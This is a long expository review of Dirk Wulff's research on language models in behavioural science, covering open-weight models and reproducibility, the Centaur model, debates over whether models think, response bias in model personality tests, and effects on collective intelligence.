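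An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect. Researchers can keep the exact version they used in a study and analyze sensitive data without sending it to a company. Companies can change closed models at any time. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yax and colleagues tried to reproduce their ChatGPT and GPT-4 results three months later and could not. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) urges psychologists to prioritize open models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* is slightly less strict. It argues that closed models are generally ill-suited to science, with some notable exceptions, and that researchers should justify their choice of model.

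Open models have drawbacks. According to the tutorial, large models of its time needed up to 300 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has, although a smaller, compressed model ran in about 16 gigabytes. Open models also require programming skills that a chatbot does not. Published parameters do not show what text a model was trained on, so a researcher may be unable to rule out that the training data included the study whose results the model is predicting.

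In a PNAS paper by Binz and colleagues, four groups of scientists debated much broader questions about language models in science, writing separate statements and replying to one another. Eric Schulz's group compared working with a model to working with a research assistant, and had GPT-4 write the first draft of its statement. Emily Bender's group considered the models overhyped and preferred specialized tools. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman wanted humans to keep control over which problems science pursues, and human understanding to remain its goal.

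Wulff signed the statement by Marco Marelli's group in Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* The preprint credits him with reviewing and editing the text but not with drafting it. The group favors shared principles over strict regulation. It says researchers should disclose which models they used and how, ideally publishing their prompts and the responses. They should also take full responsibility for the results and watch for bias against people and scientists outside rich Western countries. The group rejects the comparison of models to research assistants, because an assistant can explain her reasons, learn from correction and answer for her mistakes. It also opposes a ban, which it expects would lead researchers to use models in secret.

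Wulff and many other researchers later wrote *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, which lists what a study should report to meet the call for transparency.

### Five problems in cognitive science

Wulff states his own position most broadly in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025), a review first posted that year and revised in February 2026. It discusses five old complaints about cognitive science.

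| Problem | What language models could do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines work in isolation | Map research by meaning, so that links appear despite different terms | Judge which links matter |
| Theories are vague | Help turn verbal theories into equations or code | Check the assumptions and test the predictions |
| Constructs and measures overlap | Find overlaps and propose new groupings | Define the constructs and judge validity |
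| Each model covers one task | Predict behavior across many tasks | Explain successes and failures |
| Research neglects context and individual differences | Extract patterns from everyday text and simulate different groups | Check the results with real people |

The evidence is uneven across the rows. For overlapping measures, the review relies largely on the 2025 embedding study. For isolated disciplines, it cites an experiment in which models and neuroscientists had to tell a real abstract from a version with altered results. The models chose correctly about 80% of the time and the neuroscientists about 60%. This shows that the models can pick the likelier result in a narrow test, but not that they can bring two disciplines together.

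In work related to the problem of vague theories, Wulff, Kamil Fulawka and Hertwig have used language models to extract people's reasons for risky choices from free text. The review describes a study that takes this approach, in which researchers wrote dozens of possible reasons as exact rules for choosing. For instance, "I wanted to avoid ending up with nothing" could become a rule to pick the option with the smaller chance of paying zero. A language model then matched participants' explanations to the rules. Differences in the reasons people gave accounted for their choices better than prospect theory did.

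This could help with a difficulty in Wulff's early research, where researchers often could not tell from a person's choice and the record of her draws how she had used what she saw. Her explanation adds information, but she may make up a reason to fit a choice she has already made. The rule would then match the choice without having produced it.

In their review, Wulff and Mata warn that good predictions may come from shortcuts that explain nothing about the mind, and that merging constructs automatically may create a false consensus. They also suggest that students first learn to build theories and models by hand, because researchers who delegate too much may lose the ability to check the results. They conclude that language models should complement human expertise rather than fully automate research.

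### Centaur and simulated participants

Wulff also has a German Research Foundation grant of €617,320 to study generalizability, or how far findings hold beyond the tasks and people studied. In 2025, Marcel Binz and many co-authors, including Wulff, presented Centaur, a model meant to generalize, in *Nature*. They took the language model Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, written out as text. A typical text describes two slot machines, lists a participant's choices and payoffs so far, and stops before the next choice. The model's probabilities for the next word are used to predict that choice.

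According to the review by Wulff and Mata, Centaur predicted behavior better than models designed for particular tasks, including in tasks it was not trained on. The *Nature* paper claimed more broadly that Centaur can predict and simulate behavior in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Neither claim settles whether such a model has anything like human cognition.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested the larger claim with 30 short moral scenarios. They changed the meaning of each by changing a few words. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him" in the reworded version. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The average rating of the beard scenario rose from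 −2.94 in the original to 0.48 in the reworded version. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, one of four models in the study, hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

Centaur's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.61 on the reworded ones. Llama 3.1 without the extra training did about as well on the reworded scenarios, at 0.64, so training on millions of human responses brought no visible benefit here. Rewording moved the average human rating by 2.20 points and Centaur's by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to similar text than to similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

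The size of the drop is partly misleading, because the original correlation of 0.99 was very easy to reach. People rated every original scenario as clearly good or bad, with averages near +3 or −3. A rule that gave all the good deeds one score and all the bad deeds another would also correlate with those averages at 0.99. Many of the reworded scenarios fall in between, so they are a harder test as well as a less familiar one. This weakens the claim that rewording broke a close match between models and people, but it also means there was little evidence of a close match before.

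Another limitation is that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may handle the rewordings better. Better results from newer models would not support the claim about Centaur, though, because that claim has to hold for Centaur itself, and moral ratings are certainly an experiment that can be expressed in natural language.

In their review, Wulff and Mata accept part of the criticism. They write that Centaur can be brittle and sensitive to small changes in a task, and they do not regard simulated participants as substitutes for real ones. They would use simulations to explore how a theory might apply to different groups and to find where researchers most need human data. Schröder and colleagues would allow models in pilot testing but not as a source of a study's primary data. The two sides are fairly close on this point, but they differ more over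 whether a model like Centaur can become a general account of human behavior, which Wulff and Mata still consider a promising direction.

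## Studying language models themselves: cognition, personality and group decisions

Whether a model like Centaur could explain human thought depends partly on whether language models can be said to think. Wulff addressed that question in 2025 with Mata and Zak Hussain, the lead author of the tutorial on open models. In 2026 he turned to the more easily tested question of whether models have stable personalities that psychological tests can measure.

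### "Just a next-token predictor" and "just a machine"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named "Justaism", in which critics claim that a language model cannot think because it is "just" something simple, without saying what ability it lacks. They use "cognition" broadly, without an exact definition, to mean thought, reasoning or understanding in a sense that could include animals.

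The more common of the two arguments is that language models have no cognition because developers train them mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The assumption is that such a simple goal can produce only a simple system, and that a simple system cannot have cognition.

Hussain and colleagues reject the assumption that a simple goal can produce only simple abilities. By the same reasoning, they write, humans are "just next-child producers", because natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants. Yet it produced brains that can do algebra. Complex abilities can develop if they help to reach a simple goal. For example, people write to persuade, explain or complain, and a model that infers a writer's aim can better predict the next word. Hussain and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire such intermediate strategies, and note that several prominent theories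 of the brain give prediction a central role.

They also reply that developers now train most models further, with human feedback and rule-based rewards, so the claim that a model has learned only to predict text is often false. This reply is weaker because they concede that most of the training data and computing still went into prediction.

The second argument is that cognition is by definition a human capacity, so attributing it to a machine is a category error. Hussain and colleagues accept the logic but find the definition too narrow to be useful. Researchers once attributed emotion and self-awareness only to humans, and they learned more about animals after they stopped.

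A milder version allows machine cognition in principle but demands very strong evidence, because people readily see minds in simple programs. The authors agree that this naive anthropomorphism is a mistake, but reply that anthropocentrism, the habit of treating human thought as too special to occur elsewhere, is also a mistake. For example, people often prefer a human adviser to an algorithm that does as well or better. This doesn't fully answer the milder version, because showing that people have both biases doesn't settle how strong the evidence should be. The authors' practical advice is better. They think critics should say which kind of cognition they mean and what would count as evidence, and then apply the same standard to humans.

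Hussain and colleagues write that "the jury is still out" on whether language models have cognition. They do not fault critics who give substantive reasons, such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

That exemption covers a lot. The paper lists "stochastic parrots" among the dismissive labels, but Bender and her co-authors, who coined the phrase in 2021, supported it with a similar argument about meaning. The rebuttal therefore works against people who repeat the phrase as if it were self-evident, but it doesn't answer that argument.

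### Testing the comparison with evolution

A careful critic can drop the claim about simple goals and argue about evidence instead. Human-like conversation is normally good evidence of thought because we know of few other ways to produce it. But developers train language models to reproduce human text, so we should expect human-like text from a model whether or not it thinks. The comparison with evolution doesn't answer this argument, because natural selection did not reward our ancestors for imitating another species that could already think.

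In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call arguments of this type superfluity arguments, which hold that the training already explains the behavior, so there is no need to suppose a mind as well. They reply that the two explanations may not compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a logic problem, so a model might learn to do the first by learning to do the second. An explanation in terms of reasoning also lets us predict which other problems the model should solve, while "it predicts tokens" fits any result.

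Grzankowski and colleagues think the superfluity argument does count against a model's reports of conscious experience. The training text contains many such reports, which plausibly explains why a model produces them. For abilities like reasoning, the argument mostly shows that fluent conversation is poor evidence and that unfamiliar problems are a better test. Hussain and colleagues could accept this, since they also call for clear empirical benchmarks.

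The comparison also mixes two levels. Scott Alexander uses it in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, but admits that it is "slightly off" for this reason. Evolution produced the brain's learning methods, much as companies design a model's training. Next-token prediction corresponds to what a brain does during one lifetime, which Alexander takes to be largely predicting what it will sense next. Steven Byrnes similarly compares the genome to program code and lifetime learning to training in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that what animals learn disappears when each generation dies, leaving only a slight shift in inherited traits. A model's training, by contrast, accumulates directly in its parameters.

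Byrnes and Pope were arguing about how AI will develop, not about whether it thinks. Their points are good reasons not to infer much about models from human evolution, but they do not save the assumption that simple goals always produce simple systems, because a single counterexample refutes it. That counterexample does not refute the narrower claim that predicting *text* is not enough. To answer that claim, Hussain and colleagues need the closer parallel with the predictive brain, which depends on theories of the brain that are still open to dispute.

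It also tempts people to reason in the opposite direction, from models to humans. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses that word for the biased belief that human cognition works like a language model, which people may adopt because the models sound human. Wulff comes close to this view in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *How artificial intelligence is transforming psychology*. He says that models solve complex problems without conscious experience or deep understanding "in the human sense", which suggests to him that simple mechanisms such as pattern recognition can explain some abilities once thought uniquely human. This suggestion needs more support, because a person and a model may reach the same answer in different ways. The interview is also more definite than the paper about what models lack.

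### Individual differences in word ratings

If models do have stable characters, they should differ from one another in consistent ways, beyond a general tendency to give high or low answers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for such differences in *Machine individuality*, using a task from research on word meaning. Ten open-weight models with 14 to 235 billion parameters rated up to 107,083 words on 14 scales, including how arousing, concrete, funny or masculine each word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale, which produced about 74.9 million usable ratings.

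They then split each rating into parts:

y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, τ is how far the models together place this word from that average, and β is the model's general tendency to rate high or low. ι is the model's consistent deviation on this particular word, and ε is noise between repetitions. Suppose the overall average is 4 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), the models together put "nurse" 1.5 points lower, and one model rates everything 0.5 points higher than the others do. We would expect that model to give "nurse" a 3. If it consistently gives a 2, its ι for the word is −1.

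These word-specific deviations accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. Agreement among the models accounted for 32.1%, and general bias and noise accounted for the remaining half or so. In simulated data with no word-specific differences, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variation to such differences.

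The simulation rules out chance as an explanation, but not every response style. In this equation, β can only move all of a model's ratings up or down by the same amount. If the models together rate two words 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and one model rates them 1 and 5 because it tends to use the ends of the scale, its β is zero and the differences count as individuality.

A further test suggests that models differ in more than how far they stretch the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, and then from other models' deviations on those 13. The model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much as the other models' deviations did. If stretching were the only difference, the two should have predicted about equally well.

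There is fairly good evidence that models differ in how they judge particular words. Calling these differences "individuality" is reasonable, but they fall far short of a personality. The paper leaves open whether they persist when words appear in context and whether they predict other model behavior.

### Personality tests and response bias

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires written for people. Wulff examined this practice with Jelena Meyer and David Garcia of the University of Konstanz. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares the responses of 56 models on 29 instruments with those of large human samples. Five of the instruments measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 concern risk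 taking and include questionnaires and choices between gambles. Decisions from experience appear only in a side analysis, in which the models continued real participants' records.

Good questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. A nervous person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with both is showing a response bias. Meyer and colleagues describe the answer x of respondent i to item j as

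x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones, so the trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions while the bias pushes them the same way. With R_f and R_r for the average answers to forward and reverse items, the estimates are

θ = m + (R_f − R_r)/2 and b = (R_f + R_r)/2 − m.

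On a five-point scale, the midpoint is 3. A model that averages 4 on the forward items and 4 on the reverse items has a trait score of 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, which is neutral, and a bias of (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. A model that averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items has a trait score of 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 and a bias of (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0.

By the same reasoning, if a group's members differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, so the correlation ρ between the two will be negative, whereas ρ will be positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. Leaving noise aside, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, or 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across the five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

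These percentages concern differences *between* models and do not mean that bias determines 81–90% of any one model's answers. If every model were equally calm, calmness would contribute nothing to the differences. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the correlations somewhat and the bias share to about 78–87%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

#### Response orthogonality

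Meyer and colleagues coined the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which trait and bias favor opposite responses. An instrument is fully orthogonal when half its items are reverse-keyed. For choices between gambles, the equivalent is to label the risky option "A" in half the problems and "B" in the rest, so that a preference for the letter B is not mistaken for a preference for risk.

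If a model answers 4 to every item, its neuroticism score depends on how the items are keyed. Scorers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, so a 4 becomes a 2. The model will score 4 if all the items are forward-keyed, 2 if all are reverse-keyed, and 3 if the two kinds are balanced. A researcher could make it look nervous or calm just by choosing the items.

Psychologists usually check a scale by measuring how strongly the answers to its items correlate. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation among the models' answers was 0.61, which would normally suggest that the scale measures something real. On balanced instruments, it was near zero. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with this measure of consistency for the models, compared with −0.41 for people. The result was similar under all ten ways of presenting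 the items and recording the answers, so an odd prompt is unlikely to explain it.

#### Larger models and safety tests

More capable models showed less bias, but the evidence is thin. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size and not reliably for any trait. On the paper's index, average bias was 0.48 for the open models, 0.23 for the ten proprietary models and 0.09 for the average human profile. The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, whereas a tendency to please the user would presumably make most of them agree too much.

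This matters for safety because some researchers use such tests to judge whether a model is prone to risky choices, and bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality ones (0.30). A safety team that uses a questionnaire with only forward items could rank models by their tendency to choose high numbers. The team should balance the items and the option labels, and report trait and bias separately. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items, though they have not tested this. Their results have little bearing on safety tests that give a model tools and observe what it does, because those tests do not depend on self-description.

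The panel's ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions, and all date from spring 2026 or earlier. Their reasoning mode was off during the risk tests, and they may well choose differently with it on. Several of the open models are different sizes from the same family, so 56 overstates the number of independent cases. In one gambling task, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, and a model that did the same would appear to have a position bias.

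### Other evidence on model personality

A 2025 study by Greg Serapio-García and co-authors in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reached a more positive conclusion, reporting that personality tests can give reliable and valid scores for language models. Meyer and colleagues cite the study and reply that such reliability figures need checking against the proportion of reverse-keyed items. That is fair for reliability, but validity also depends on whether a score predicts what a model later writes, which a balanced questionnaire alone cannot establish.

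In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) showed models a Taiwanese student's answers to one questionnaire and asked them to predict that student's answers to six others, repeating this for 272 students. The larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between traits but exaggerated it. Internal activity in the larger instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern, though the study does not establish that the models used it to answer. These findings are compatible with Wulff's result, because a model can learn that lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life without being lonely itself.

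An independent critique reached a similar conclusion to Meyer and colleagues. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models with Big Five items adapted for language models. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable from one another. Alignment training, which developers use to make models helpful and safe, moved scores toward socially desirable traits. If it moves most models in the same direction, that would help explain why they differ so little. Models may then share a real tendency that an analysis of their differences would miss.

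### Language models and group decisions

Wulff also co-wrote a broader perspective article with 27 others, led by Jason Burton of Copenhagen Business School, with Hertwig as last author. *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez et al., 2024) considers how the models affect the ability of groups to solve problems that no member could solve alone. It reviews evidence and gives advice but reports no new experiment.

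The Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* describes several potential benefits. Translation and writing help could let more people join a discussion on equal terms. Models could also speed up the search for ideas, summarize different opinions and help a group find common ground.

One risk is that people stop contributing to shared sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow because they can ask a chatbot instead. Another is false consensus. If 70% of the online text on a question favors one view, a model that always gives the most likely answer will favor that view every time, and its users may conclude that hardly anyone disagrees. The paper calls on developers to disclose where their training data come from and suggests outside audits and monitoring.

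Later research supports the concern about diversity. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models about the same topics with 200 differently worded prompts and measured how varied the claims in their answers were. Newer models tended to give more varied claims than older ones, but nearly all gave less variety than a basic web search. The study measured what models write, not what their users come to believe. A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* cites, comes closer to measuring the effect on people. It found that generative AI made individuals' writing more creative but made different people's work more alike.

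Groups may also consist partly or entirely of models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that the behavior of such groups changes with their size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. Even a perfect test of one model's character might therefore reveal little about how a group of its copies would behave.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Wulff said that AI can help with social problems only with "the right ethical guardrails in place", and that people always need to know when they are dealing with AI. He also described projects that use AI to persuade people to adopt evidence-based positions, for example on climate policy. When the interviewer said this sounded a bit like manipulation, he called it an important point and stressed transparency. Transparency would address deception, but it would do less to prevent the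 loss of diversity that worried Burton and colleagues, since a chatbot can move many people toward the same view even if they all know it is AI.
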